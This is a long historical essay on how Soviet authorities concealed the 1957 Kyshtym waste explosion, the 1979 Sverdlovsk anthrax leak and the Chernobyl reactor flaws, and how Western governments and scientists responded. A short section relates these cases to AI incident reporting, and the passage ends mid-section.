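# State Concealment of Technological Accidents to Avoid Appearing Reckless

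## What does it mean for a state to conceal an accident, and from whom?

Governments that run dangerous technology have sometimes hidden its accidents from their own citizens and from other countries. Three Soviet cases are among the best documented. In 1957 a tank of radioactive waste blew up at a plutonium plant near Kyshtym, in the Urals. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk, and in 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Ukraine. Soviet officials hid all three at first, and some details of each stayed hidden for much longer. One possible reason is that admitting the accidents would have made the government look careless, including to its Cold War enemies.

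In the autumn of 1957, farmers near a Soviet plutonium plant got orders to slaughter their livestock, bury their crops and plough up their fields. Rabl's *The Nuclear Disaster of Kyshtym 1957 and the Politics of the Cold War* (2012) recounts that nobody gave them an official reason, though they could guess that something had gone badly wrong at the plant. Almost three decades later, the operators at Chernobyl were running an RBMK reactor without knowing how another reactor of that type had failed at Leningrad in 1975. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear agency, states that the staff "were not aware of the nature and causes" of the Leningrad accident. The farmers needed news within hours, whereas the operators could have been told at any time in the eleven years before their own accident.

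### Silence, denial and half the truth

Concealment here means any deliberate act that keeps others from learning of an accident, its size or its cause. Chernov and Sornette (2016) use the term more broadly in *Man-made Catastrophes and Risk Information Concealment*, a study of some 25 disasters. They also include cases where facts fail to reach the people who need them, perhaps only because of complexity or miscommunication. The Leningrad accident is hard to classify under the narrower definition. The IAEA's advisers attributed the Chernobyl staff's ignorance of it to poor communication between the organisations that ran the plants, and did not show that anyone meant to keep the staff uninformed. The effect on the engineers on shift was the same either way, but deliberate secrecy and poor communication need different remedies.

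The simplest form of concealment is silence. Soviet officials made no statement about the explosion in the Urals, and when the evening sky turned an odd bluish violet, the regional press speculated about polar lights. A state can also deny an accident once others allege it. In March 1980, after reports of an anthrax leak in Sverdlovsk had appeared in the West, the Soviet news agency Tass replied with an article called "A Germ of Lying", which Wampler and Blanton describe in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (2001). Tass also claimed falsely that the dead had eaten tainted meat. A false cause holds up better than a bare denial because it explains the deaths. The evidence against this one was not published until 1994, when *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979*, by Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, reported that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip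 downwind of the military facility. The KGB, the Soviet security service, had also removed evidence by confiscating hospital records after the outbreak, according to PBS Frontline's *The 1979 Anthrax Leak in Sverdlovsk*.

Partial disclosure means admitting that an accident happened while hiding its scale or cause. It is probably the hardest form of concealment to catch, because a plausible account can satisfy people who would have kept asking questions if the state had said nothing. In August 1986, Soviet scientists gave foreign experts in Vienna a long account of the Chernobyl accident that blamed it almost entirely on operators who had broken the rules. A Soviet commission found in 1991 that reports to the government had identified some of the reactor's design defects by late May or early June 1986. The Vienna papers omitted those defects. The IAEA's advisers found the Soviet account plausible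 and later acknowledged that they had not tried to come up with alternatives. Some other analysts could not make the published figures work and looked for what was missing. The advisers revised their judgement in 1992.

### Who is kept in the dark

A government can tell one group what it hides from another. The National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019) includes the Soviet record of a meeting on 29 April 1986, three days after the explosion. That day, a working group of the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, approved three separate texts about the accident: one for publication in print, one for the leaders of "a number of capitalist countries" and one for the leaders of "a number of socialist countries" (National Security Archive translation).

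A state most obviously conceals an accident from its own public. The head of the KGB assured the Politburo that the population was calm, then added, in the record that the National Security Archive published, that "only a small circle of people know about the accident."

Officials also hide information from their superiors, and ministries hide it from each other. The Energy Ministry's first report on Chernobyl told the Politburo that the fire was out and that nobody needed to evacuate the nearby city. The report was badly wrong, whoever was at fault. Sverdlovsk is a clearer example. Boris Yeltsin, who was the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, later recalled an official conclusion that a dog had carried the anthrax, and said that the KGB admitted the military cause only afterwards. In 1992, when he was president of Russia, Yeltsin complained that some of the country's own experts had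 done everything they could to keep the truth about the weapons programme from him, as Wampler and Blanton report.

A state can keep an accident hidden from a rival country's public even after that country's government has found out. Rabl writes that by 1960 the CIA had a clear picture of the Urals explosion from informants and aerial photographs, but that it, like the Soviet Union, kept the matter from the public. American voters therefore still did not know about it.

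Allies are a separate audience because they may expect better treatment than enemies, and because their governments can also hide the accident from their own citizens. Poland's state news agency first reported the Chernobyl accident on 28 April by relaying Tass bulletins, and most Poles learned of it from Western radio, according to Polskie Radio's *How Poland's state news agency soft-pedaled Chernobyl disaster under communist rule* (2026). Bulgaria's state news agency, BTA, says, drawing on its own archive, that it put its fullest early coverage, including the path of the radioactive cloud, in a confidential bulletin. Such bulletins probably reached several hundred people.

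The last group is people who run similar technology in any country. They overlap with all the other groups, because a Soviet plant director, an engineer in an allied country and a Western utility could all use information about what caused a reactor accident. After Chernobyl, leaders of seven industrialised countries asked Moscow for this information so that other nuclear countries could avoid a repeat. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, pressed the Politburo to inform the West and especially the socialist countries, because they used reactors that the USSR had supplied.

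### The warning and the lesson

An immediate warning is news of an accident that reaches people in danger in time for them to protect themselves, usually within hours or days. A technical lesson is knowledge of why the accident happened, which lets others who run similar technology prevent a repeat. A family living downwind of a reactor fire does not need to know which part broke, but an engineer at a similar reactor learns little from news of the fire alone.

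Warnings lose their value quickly, so a government that fully discloses an accident after two weeks has already failed the people who breathed the contaminated air on the first day. Even a late disclosure can do some good, though, because its technical lessons stay useful for as long as anyone runs the same kind of machine.

But lessons can also be lost without secrecy. In 1983 engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered a flaw in the RBMK's emergency shutdown. The control rods had graphite sections attached, and as a fully raised rod came down, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs neutrons, so the shutdown system could briefly raise the reactor's power there. According to *Reasons and scale of the accident*, on the Chornobyl plant's website, tests that December revealed the same effect at Chernobyl's Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded. The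 chief designer told the other RBMK plants and promised changes, but none followed, and the IAEA's advisers concluded that the matter was "apparently" forgotten. The agency's director general wrote that the USSR had also not acted on the lessons of the well-known 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in the United States, after which American operators and regulators changed a great deal.

A state can reveal the danger from an accident without revealing its cause, or the reverse. It can evacuate people at once and hide the cause for years. It can also send its engineers a secret circular about the cause and tell the public nothing. This may make another accident less likely, but it leaves the victims of this one unwarned.

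### Reasons to keep quiet

A state may conceal an accident for several reasons at once. One is reputational, in that it wants to keep rivals, allies or the public from judging it careless or incompetent. This motive is not unique to the Soviet Union. Rabl attributes the CIA's long silence about Kyshtym partly to concern for the image of the young nuclear industry.

Default secrecy occurs when rules that classify a whole programme keep an accident secret, without anyone separately deciding to hide it. Although this is less a motive than the lack of one, it still counts as concealment because people wrote the rules deliberately and officials who knew of the accident kept applying them.

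The arms race had produced many secrecy rules. The Mayak plant in the Urals dated from 1946 and supplied the first Soviet atomic bomb by 1949, after which Moscow kept demanding more bombs in less time. Its workers lived in Cheliabinsk-40, one of ten closed nuclear cities. Brown's *The Kyshtym Explosion* describes how the authorities vetted employees for political reliability and had them sign secrecy oaths. The city did not appear on maps until 1989. *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that when the Soviet government admitted the explosion that June, Tass said it had been kept secret because it happened at a military plant.

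Soviet secrecy reached well beyond the bomb programme. Leonid Vladimirov, a former Soviet journalist, describes the censorship from experience in *'Glavlit'* (Vladimirov, 1972). Censors consulted a secret index of more than 300 pages, and editors needed special permission each time they wanted to print news of fires, explosions, rail accidents, or air, naval and mine disasters inside the country. They could report accidents outside the socialist camp. A separate atomic censor had to approve any mention of atomic energy, whether peaceful or military, even in science fiction. Vladimirov knew of material that stayed in that censor's office for five months. Under this system, a domestic accident went unreported unless someone obtained permission to publish it. Because this applied even to train crashes, silence about an accident is little evidence of what officials feared.

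Hiding a treaty breach is a narrower motive, and among these cases it applies mainly to Sverdlovsk. The Soviet Union had signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons. Some scientists pointed out at the time that the convention allowed defensive research, so an anthrax leak would not by itself have proved a violation. But it would have raised the question of what the facility was making and how much.

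Officials may also want to avoid panic. On 26 April 1986 the KGB in Kyiv reported on its efforts to stop leaks and "false and alarmist" rumours about Chernobyl, in a message quoted in the Ukrainian Institute of National Memory's *O que o governo soviético (não) escondeu sobre Chernobyl*. Officials can state this motive without embarrassment, which is a reason to be a little wary of it.

Officials may also hide an accident from their superiors to protect their own careers, without any concern for the country's reputation. At a Politburo session in July 1986, representatives of the agencies involved in Chernobyl tried to shift the blame onto one another, according to the National Security Archive.

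"The state" is therefore an imprecise term, because different offices wanted different things, even within the same few days. *Political Fallout* (2017), a history of the emergency response at Chernobyl, describes a civil defence organisation that urged the government to inform people and move them to safety quickly, while the Communist Party and the KGB had other fears.

The audience from which an accident is hidden also depends on the motive. A frightened manager hides it from Moscow. An official who fears panic hides it from the neighbours, and one who fears exposure of a treaty breach hides it from the other signatories. Default secrecy keeps it from everyone without clearance, and a government worried about its reputation hides it from anyone whose good opinion it wants. Whom officials told is some evidence of their motive, but rarely enough to establish it.

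### The three Soviet cases

| Accident | Technology | Official story | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym, 29 September 1957 | Waste tank at a military plutonium plant | No statement; regional press speculated about polar lights | 16 June 1989 |
| Sverdlovsk, April 1979 | Anthrax at a military biological facility | Tainted meat | 27 May 1992 |
| Chernobyl, 26 April 1986 | RBMK power reactor | Silence at first; later, errors by the operators | 28 April 1986 (the accident); 1987 (the control rod flaw) |

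The dates in the last column simplify the history. Yeltsin privately told the American president about Sverdlovsk in February 1992, three months before he spoke about it publicly, and a general in the Russian defence ministry was still rejecting the account in 1998.

### Why ask this about AI?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (2024) uses "incident" only for events that lead to actual harm, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a "hazard".

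The question arises for AI partly because the arrangements for telling others about accidents are still being developed. Incident reporting is a standing arrangement, voluntary or required by law, for telling a regulator, other operators or the public about accidents and near misses. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* offers countries a shared format for these reports. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) uses nine case studies from safety-critical industries to examine what the United States might do. Its framework raises similar questions about audiences and motives, since it covers who sends and receives a report, whether the reporter can stay anonymous, whether near misses count and what happens afterwards.

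Companies and governments are also competing over AI, and either might prefer that a competitor not hear about a failure. An important difference from the Soviet cases is that private companies build most of the leading AI systems, whereas the Soviet state owned its reactors and laboratories. A government can conceal only what it knows, and the company will usually know first. AI accidents may also be harder for outsiders to detect. Fallout from Chernobyl drifted over other countries, which could detect it without being told, but a near miss inside a company's own computers may leave no trace that anyone else can measure.

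## What happened at Kyshtym in 1957, and how was it hidden for 32 years?

The accident happened at the Mayak plutonium plant, about 15 kilometres east of the town of Kyshtym. People abroad named it after Kyshtym because, as Brown notes, it was the only nearby settlement on published maps.

### A plant built in a hurry

Work on the plant's closed city began in November 1945, three months after the bombing of Hiroshima. In a 1992 history of Soviet warhead production for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, Cochran and Norris cite a report that 70,000 prisoners from 12 labour camps did the construction work. The first reactor took 18 months to build and started up in June 1948 with all the uranium then available in the country.

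Working at this speed exposed workers to high doses of radiation. In 1951 the average employee of the chemical separation plant, which extracted plutonium from used reactor fuel, received 113 rem. The ministry's own limit was about 30 rem a year, and a typical modern limit is 5.

From 1949 to 1951, the separation plant poured its most radioactive liquid waste into the Techa, a small river. The waste contained about 2.75 million curies of radioactivity, where one curie is 37 billion atomic decays per second. Some 28,000 people lived in villages along the banks, and many of them drank from the river, but nobody warned them. After a survey in the summer of 1951 found heavy contamination, the plant began sending the waste to a lake with no outlet instead. Mayak had therefore already hidden one large release from its neighbours six years before the tank exploded.

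### How the tank exploded

In 1953 the plant opened an underground store for its worst waste, with room for 20 stainless steel tanks of 300 cubic metres each in a concrete trench about eight metres deep. The plant kept the waste there for about a year, then treated it again to recover more plutonium and uranium. Radioactive decay heated the waste, so cooling water had to flow around each tank.

The waste was also a chemical hazard. Workers dissolved the used fuel in nitric acid and used acetate to make the uranium and plutonium settle out as solids. The leftover liquid contained up to 100 grams of sodium nitrate and 80 grams of sodium acetate per litre. The two salts are harmless when dissolved in water, but if the mixture dries out and gets hot enough, the nitrate gives off oxygen and the acetate burns in it. Cochran and Norris compare the dried residue to gunpowder.

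They describe how the waste store failed gradually. Some of the instruments that monitored the tanks failed, and the radiation in the trench was too strong for anyone to repair them. The tanks stood in water and slowly rose as their contents evaporated, which broke the seals on the waste pipes and contaminated the cooling water. The plant lacked the capacity to treat this water as well, so operators switched to cooling the tanks intermittently. The cooling failed completely in one tank that nobody could monitor.

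Accounts differ on when the cooling failed and whether anyone knew. Rabl writes that nobody noticed the failure. Kabakchi, Putilov and Nazin write in *Data Analysis and Physicochemical Modeling of the Radiation Accident* (1995) that the plant shut down a faulty cooler on one tank in 1956. Its specialists wrongly calculated that the waste would stay stable without cooling, and left the tank alone for more than a year. According to the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority's *The Kyshtym accident, 29th September 1957* (2007), the cooling failed on the day of the explosion.

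The third version is hard to believe. By a rough calculation, 20 million curies of such waste gives off a little under 100 kilowatts of heat, which would take about two weeks to boil away even 50 tonnes of water. The tank had probably been drying out for weeks at least.

Kabakchi and colleagues also tested whether the dried salts could have caused the damage by heating samples of about a tenth of a gram. A mixture of 70 per cent nitrate and 30 per cent acetate reacted strongly at 385 °C, while one with only 10 per cent acetate reacted slowly and gave off about an eighth as much heat. They calculated that 30 tonnes of dry salts would have exploded with the force of 2.4 to 4.1 tonnes of TNT, enough to burst the tank and throw its contents a kilometre into the air. Most other estimates are 5 to 10 tonnes, though at least one is as high as 100. Most accounts put the temperature in the tank at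 about 350 °C, slightly below what the samples needed to react strongly. Kabakchi and colleagues name a spark from a faulty instrument as the trigger, which could explain how the salts exploded at the lower temperature.

The tank blew up at 4.20 p.m. on Sunday 29 September 1957, throwing its 160-tonne concrete lid 25 metres. According to Brown, the plant had no plan for a nuclear emergency, and its leaders were out of town and later turned up at the Moscow circus.

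### Why the published figures disagree

The explosion ejected about 20 million curies of radioactivity. Roughly nine-tenths fell within five kilometres of the tank, and the other 2 million curies drifted north-east in a cloud that reached the city of Tyumen after 11 hours. Sources commonly give either 20 million or 2 million curies for the release, and both are correct, because the smaller figure counts only the cloud. Tass gave only the smaller figure in 1989, and compared it with 50 million curies for Chernobyl.

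Figures for the contaminated area vary even more, because they depend on the level of contamination used to define it. Scientists mapped the strip by its strontium-90, a long-lived product of nuclear fission that the body takes up into bone as if it were calcium. At a common threshold of a tenth of a curie per square kilometre, about twice what fallout from weapons tests had already left on the ground, the strip covered 15,000 to 23,000 square kilometres, where about 270,000 people lived. The Soviet authorities set their threshold for moving people out at two curies per square kilometre, which gives an area of 1,000 square kilometres with about 10,000 inhabitants. In 1989 Tass described this smaller area, a trail 105 kilometres long and 8 to 9 wide.

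There is less dispute about how many people had to leave, which was about 10,700. But Tass also said that they "were urgently evacuated", as the Los Angeles Times reported, and for most of them this was untrue. Cochran and Norris collected the dates from Soviet publications:

| Time after the explosion | People moved | Average strontium-90 (curies per km²) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 days | about 1,100 | 500 |
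| by 250 days | 280 | 65 |
| by 250 days | 2,000 | 18 |
| by 330 days | 4,200 | 8.9 |
| by 670 days | 3,100 | 3.3 |

Only about one in ten evacuees left within the first two weeks, and the last group left in the summer of 1959. Soviet publications differ even on the size of the first group, with totals ranging from 600 to 1,500. Brown attributes the delay partly to cost. New villages were expensive, so the authorities left farmers in place and had monitors buy up and destroy the most contaminated produce.

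### Keeping it quiet

The newspaper *Chelyabinsky Rabochy* published its article about an aurora on 6 October, a week after the explosion and around the time the first villagers were leaving. It is not clear that anyone planted the story. People had seen the strange sky, and under the censorship Vladimirov described, a wrong guess about its cause was much safer to print than news of an accident.

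The plant's managers could not deny the accident inside the closed city, because employees had watched the fallout come down. Brown reports that 3,000 employees quit their well-paid jobs in the following months. The managers spent 11 million roubles persuading residents that the city was safe, and also made it safer by turning contaminated vehicles away at the gates. Employees stopped leaving, and some who had left asked to come back.

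The farmers outside got much less. They had heard the blast and noticed a "gray rain", and kept harvesting. The next day, soldiers in protective suits told them to bury the harvest, which adults and children did with their bare hands.

Even people the state later sent into the area did not always learn what had happened there. Soran and Stillman (1982), in *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster*, a report from the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, quote an account of troops who trained on contaminated ground near Chelyabinsk. The troops had been told that a reactor exploded in 1956. Both the cause and the year were wrong, but it is impossible to tell whether this was a cover story or a garbled rumour.

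In 1968 the government made part of the contaminated strip into the East Ural Nature Reserve and barred entry without authorisation. It was a convenient disguise because the government could explain, without mentioning radiation, why nobody could farm, fish or live there. According to the Norwegian Radiation Protection Authority, about 180 square kilometres near the explosion site were still off-limits in 2007.

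### How the secret came out

News of an accident reached the West within months, but the reports were too vague to be of much use. In April 1958 a Copenhagen newspaper reported a "catastrophic accident" and connected it with Soviet weapons tests. In 1959 an Austrian newspaper wrote about a serious accident at a Soviet atomic plant. By 1962 a review of nuclear incidents listed it as an unconfirmed report about a reactor, and nobody had yet published the right cause.

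Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in Britain, did most to expose the accident, but he first mentioned it almost in passing. His November 1976 *New Scientist* article, *Two decades of dissidence*, was about why Soviet scientists had become dissidents. Medvedev (1976) argued that nuclear physicists had turned against the official ban on classical genetics after buried nuclear waste exploded in the Urals. The explosion had exposed thousands of people to radiation, he wrote, and no laboratory in the country could routinely check their chromosomes for damage.

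He got several things wrong. He dated the explosion to 1958, placed it near a town called Blagoveshensk and blamed nuclear reactions in the waste, when the explosion was chemical. But he was right that stored waste had exploded, that the wind had carried the contamination far and that most of the evacuation came late. He also knew that biologists had set up research stations at the edge of the contaminated land.

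Published work from those research stations helped expose the secret. Western nuclear officials dismissed the story, and Medvedev, who could not visit the Urals or read classified files, looked for evidence in ordinary Soviet journals. He assumed that if a huge contaminated area existed, Soviet ecologists would be using it for research. He found that they had published papers on radioactive contamination in lakes, soil, plants and animals, without mentioning an accident. He used the species in each paper to work out roughly where the research had been done, and the contamination figures to estimate roughly how much had escaped. Understanding Society's *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019), a blog post by the philosopher Daniel Little, describes how Medvedev pieced together the extent of the contamination and its general cause in this way.

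The method worked because the secrecy was incomplete. A censor who read the papers one at a time may have seen nothing that revealed the accident, because only a reader who compared dozens of them would notice that they all seemed to describe the same place.

The method was better at showing that the zone existed than at measuring it. Medvedev concluded that the zone probably covered more than 1,000 square miles (2,600 square kilometres), between the two areas Soviet scientists later published. According to Kabakchi and colleagues, the same kind of analysis gave an estimated release of at least 50 million curies, more than twice the true total.

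Other scientists could check his reasoning because he had relied on published papers. Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach reviewed more than 150 Soviet articles for *Analysis of the 1957-58 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1979), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, and also found a large contaminated zone. In *Analysis of the 1957-1958 Soviet Nuclear Accident* (1980), published in *Science*, they tried to explain why the zone had so little caesium-137 compared with strontium-90, when reactors produce the two in roughly equal amounts. The most likely reason was that somebody had separated them chemically, which suggested that the contamination came from processed waste rather than a bomb or a burst reactor.

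Lev Tumerman, a Soviet scientist who emigrated to Israel in 1972, also gave an eyewitness account of a drive between Chelyabinsk and Sverdlovsk in 1960 or 1961. In letters to the *Jerusalem Post* and *The Times* of London, he described a road sign that told drivers not to stop for the next 20 or 30 kilometres and to go through at top speed. The land on both sides was empty, with "only the chimneys of destroyed houses" left standing.

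When Soran and Stillman wrote to Tumerman, his reply carefully separated what he had seen from what he had heard. He had seen at least 100 to 150 square kilometres of cleared land, where the authorities had razed the villages and banned farming, hunting and fishing. People in the area had told him that a big explosion at a military nuclear plant near Kyshtym had killed or injured many people, perhaps hundreds, but nobody could tell him what had exploded. He believed them because he thought local people would have known about a disaster on that scale. That is a good reason to believe there was an explosion, but a weaker reason to trust the number of victims.

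### Did hundreds of people die?

Medvedev also wrote of "hundreds dying" and said that nobody had published the real figures. A CIA file made public in 1977 quoted Soviet sources who said much the same. None of the three claims is based on a count of the dead or a hospital record, and all three may come from the same rumours, in which case their agreement is very weak evidence.

The doses that Soviet scientists later published do not suggest hundreds of quick deaths. The largest, about 100 roentgens, went to guards, and the dose that kills half of those exposed is between 250 and 650. (A roentgen and a rem are about the same here.) Still, Cochran and Norris give a radiation level of more than 400 roentgens an hour within 100 metres of the crater. Soldiers went in to clean up, and prisoners lived in barracks nearby. A few of them could have received fatal doses that were never published.

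Understanding Society quotes long-term research on about 21,400 residents of the contaminated strip, which attributed 27 of 1,426 cancer cases to the accident and found no rise in leukaemia deaths over 30 years. Cochran and Norris had earlier used estimated doses to project as many as 1,000 extra cancers over the lifetimes of a larger population. On this evidence, the explosion probably killed some people, most of them years later, but the claim that hundreds died soon afterwards is unproven and looks doubtful.

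### The admission of 1989

The Soviet government admitted the accident on 16 June 1989, during a dispute over a new power station. The ministry responsible for Mayak had begun building the station next to the plant in 1984, but work stopped in 1987 after public protests. According to the Deseret News, Tass mentioned the explosion in a short report on the debate in Chelyabinsk. Tass quoted Boris Nikipelov, the ministry's first deputy minister, who had told a news conference that a waste tank had exploded in 1957. Nikipelov also used the contamination to argue for the station, saying it would help to clean reservoirs contaminated since 1957 by evaporating their water.

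This account of the reservoirs was misleading because it would have led listeners to think that an accident had polluted the water. Most of the pollution came from radioactivity that the plant had deliberately dumped in the Techa, largely between 1949 and 1951. The station's site was beside an artificial lake that engineers had created on the river to contain it. Some fallout may also have landed there in 1957.

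The statement about victims is also unclear. The Los Angeles Times understood Tass to mean that there were no casualties, and the Deseret News that nobody had died. Brown writes that several dozen people with radiation poisoning went to the local hospital, which would contradict the first reading but not the second.

More detail soon followed. The first American delegation visited Mayak on 7 and 8 July 1989. Nikipelov and other Soviet specialists also wrote a paper for the IAEA, which circulated it as document INFCIRC/368. According to the IAEA's *Report On a Radiological Accident in the Southern Urals*, they prepared it in response to international concern about the consequences of the accident. The paper gave figures for the contamination and the evacuations but was far vaguer about the Techa river, stating that in the 1950s "there was pollution of individual parts of the territory". Cochran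 and Norris call these "bland words" for 76 million cubic metres of radioactive waste in the river.

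## Why did Western governments say so little about Kyshtym?

Less than eight months after the explosion, the CIA heard about it from Soviet citizens at a world's fair in Brussels. The American government apparently said nothing in public for almost 20 years, although the news would have embarrassed its main enemy. This looks like rival silence, a government's choice not to publicise an accident it knows a rival has had. But American officials may have known less than later accounts suggest, in which case less of their silence was a choice.

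### What informants told the CIA

Much of the evidence is in a file that staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) put together in June 1978, after one of the commissioners asked about the accident. It is now public as part of the NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request*. The file includes these early CIA reports:

| Date of report | What informants said |
|---|---|
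| May 1958 | An accidental atomic explosion in Chelyabinsk province that spring had killed perhaps several score people |
| March 1959 | An accident at an atomic plant at Kasli, near Kyshtym, in the winter of 1957 |
| August 1959 | An accident had contaminated soil in the province, and the authorities had resettled several communities |
| February 1961 | Radioactive waste had contaminated large areas north of Chelyabinsk, and an explosion had wrecked part of the Kyshtym plant in March 1958 |
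| December 1961 (two reports) | A "terrific explosion" in the province, in April 1960 or May 1961, after which red dust killed the leaves on the trees |

None of these informants claimed to have seen the explosion, and they disagreed about when it happened, but some of their details were good. According to the March 1959 report, every shop selling milk or meat in the town of Kamensk-Uralsky closed as a precaution against radiation, and fresh supplies arrived two days later by train and truck. A few leading citizens angered everyone else by wearing small radiation counters that ordinary people could not get. The town is north-east of the plant, the direction the cloud took.

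The February 1961 report was the most useful. Its source had worked at a building institute in the Urals where the staff talked openly about the explosion, but he did not know whether it had been nuclear or chemical. He had heard that the authorities burned down contaminated villages and let the inhabitants take only the clothes they were wearing. In August 1960, while helping with a harvest, he saw signs by the Techa river that forbade drinking the water.

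By early 1961, an analyst with these reports could have worked out that an explosion at the plutonium plant had contaminated a large area and emptied villages. Somebody at the CIA did combine some of this information, because an undated summary on the plant mentions an explosion that had exposed hundreds of people to radiation, though the cause was still unknown.

Rabl's statement that the CIA had a clear picture by 1960 also depends on aerial photographs, and the evidence for those is thinner. American aircraft had certainly photographed the area by then. In April 1960 the agency's photo interpreters described a site 18 nautical miles north of Kasli, but the title of their brief, *Probable High-Explosive Test Area* (1960), suggests they were not looking for signs of an accident. American satellites recorded abandoned villages and empty land around the plant in the 1960s and early 1970s.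 The effects of an accident are much easier to recognise in such pictures if you already know that it happened.

### Rubbish, rumours and a request for the files

A few days after Medvedev's article came out in November 1976, a reporter asked Sir John Hill, the chairman of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, about it. Hill called the story "rubbish", "pure science fiction" and "a figment of the imagination", according to Patterson (1979), a writer on nuclear power who reviewed Medvedev's book about the accident. The remarks astonished Medvedev, who had assumed that Western experts already knew about the accident. In 1971 Hill had chaired a conference session in Geneva where Soviet scientists presented some of the research that Medvedev later used as evidence, and nobody asked them a question about it.

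American officials were more careful in public, but they first looked in the wrong place because Medvedev had named the wrong town. In December 1976 the CIA's photo analysts searched for a nuclear waste burial ground near Blagoveshchensk, on the western side of the Urals, and found none. In February 1977 W. K. Benson, an intelligence official at the Energy Research and Development Administration, the forerunner of the Department of Energy, wrote that the agency knew of no Soviet atomic activity near that town. Benson added that there had been several reports of a nuclear accident in the Urals in the mid-to-late 1950s, all vague and little better than rumours.

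The reports became public because of Richard Pollock, director of the Critical Mass Energy Project, a citizens' group concerned with nuclear safety. On 2 September 1977 he asked the CIA for all its information on the disaster under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency sent 14 items on 11 November. Three were press items, and the CIA had deleted parts of the other 11. It also listed 15 documents that it withheld in full. Twelve of these date from 1958 to 1963, so they may include the best evidence of what the agency knew early on.

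One of the released reports dates from September 1976, two months before Medvedev's article. In it, an informant described an explosion at Chelyabinsk-40 that lit up the sky. The informant said that newspapers had made a flimsy attempt to explain it as the northern lights, and that casualties had filled the hospitals of Chelyabinsk. Another report, from January 1977, gave a different explanation for the empty land. Its source described a secret Soviet film of a 20-megaton bomb test on a specially built city with a subway, inhabited by goats and sheep.

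That month, NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* reported that Critical Mass had accused the CIA of keeping what it knew about the disaster secret for nearly 20 years. A CIA spokesman replied that the documents would "have to stand on their own two feet".

Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee on interior affairs, then asked the Department of Energy whether the accident had involved badly managed waste, and how American waste practices in the 1950s compared with Soviet ones. Dale Myers, the department's under secretary, answered on 27 January 1978. He did not deny the accident, and wrote that the department had known about it for some time before the CIA's release. But he saw "no basis whatsoever" in the CIA reports for blaming waste. He added that the department had been unable, in its own safety studies, to think of any "credible accident caused by the explosion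 of radioactive wastes."

This was an overstatement. One of the reports the CIA had sent to Pollock, dated March 1977, was an account by someone who had driven through the empty land in 1961. Local people had told this traveller that negligent storage of plutonium waste had caused the accident. This was hearsay, and Myers could reasonably have given it little weight, but it was some basis.

An American delegation that visited the Soviet Union to discuss nuclear safety asked about Kyshtym several times and showed its hosts a *New York Times* article. NRC staff told the commissioners in June 1978 that the hosts had said they knew nothing about the accident and that their agencies dealt only with peaceful power plants.

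Later that year, a panel of advisers on nuclear intelligence suggested that the CIA publish an unclassified account to end exaggerated stories in the press. A CIA official advised the agency's director against this on 20 October, in the secret memo *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978). The official accepted that there had been an accident, describing it as a reactor accident, but dismissed most of the released reports as "exaggerated or whimsical hearsay". Nobody was pressing the agency to say more, and the official warned that it could "get caught in the middle" of the fierce American argument over nuclear power and the storage of radioactive waste.

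### Two national laboratories disagree

Scientists at American government laboratories then argued about the accident in public. In 1979 *Science* published a sceptical paper by William Stratton and colleagues, including Harold Agnew, who had directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. They thought it "most improbable" that a waste tank had exploded, since engineers could calculate the waste's heat output exactly and build reliable cooling. According to Understanding Society, they suggested that any contamination could be fallout from bomb tests at Novaya Zemlya, more than 1,000 miles to the north.

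Stratton and colleagues also found it hard to believe that such a large area could be contaminated without more than one person discussing it in over 20 years. But Tumerman had already published his account in 1976, and Pollock had obtained the CIA's informant reports in 1977.

Trabalka, Eyman and Auerbach, the Oak Ridge scientists who had reviewed more than 150 Soviet papers, reached the opposite conclusion in *Science* in 1980. They found that a large airborne release within 50 kilometres of Kasli in the winter of 1957 to 1958 had heavily contaminated at least 25 to 100 square kilometres. Contamination across more than 1,000 square kilometres might be well above the levels left by weapons tests. According to passages quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *USSR nuclear accident 'confirmed'*, the most likely cause was "the chemical explosion of high-level radioactive wastes" from a military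 plutonium site. Their date was off by a few months, but they were right about the cause. The Soviet government did not admit the accident until 1989.

The Oak Ridge scientists did not side with Medvedev on everything. A year earlier, Patterson had described a report by Auerbach's group as disputing some of Medvedev's deductions. They were also government scientists, and their laboratory, like Los Alamos, belonged to the Department of Energy.

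In January 1982 Soran and Stillman of Los Alamos published the report they had written at the department's request. It accepted that there was a contaminated area east of Kyshtym but still rejected a waste accident as the cause. Stillman had also co-written the sceptical paper in *Science*, so the two Los Alamos denials were not independent.

Soran and Stillman assumed that Soviet engineers had copied the American plutonium plant at Hanford, in Washington state, and tried to explain the damage without a disaster. They argued that leaking fuel contaminated the reactors' cooling water, which ran into the Techa. Hanford also discharged cooling water into a river, the Columbia, but the Columbia carried about a thousand times as much water as the Techa, so the contamination was far more concentrated in the Techa. They attributed the dead trees to acid fumes from a 150-metre chimney. In their view,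 the authorities cleared the villages because they could not explain to illiterate farmers that clear water was dangerous, and burned the houses so that nobody would return.

Soran and Stillman were right that the Techa was badly contaminated, but this could not explain contamination spread by the wind. To explain that, they suggested that the plant had put liquid waste in a dry lake bed. Once the waste dried out, strong spring winds could have blown it around. Alternatively, ammonium nitrate might have collected in the clay with a flammable solvent and exploded. They pointed out that this would be "an explosion involving nuclear waste as Medvedev states", though a chemical one. This was close to the right answer, but they still concluded that "a series of relatively minor incidents" was more likely.

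### Did the experts really not believe it?

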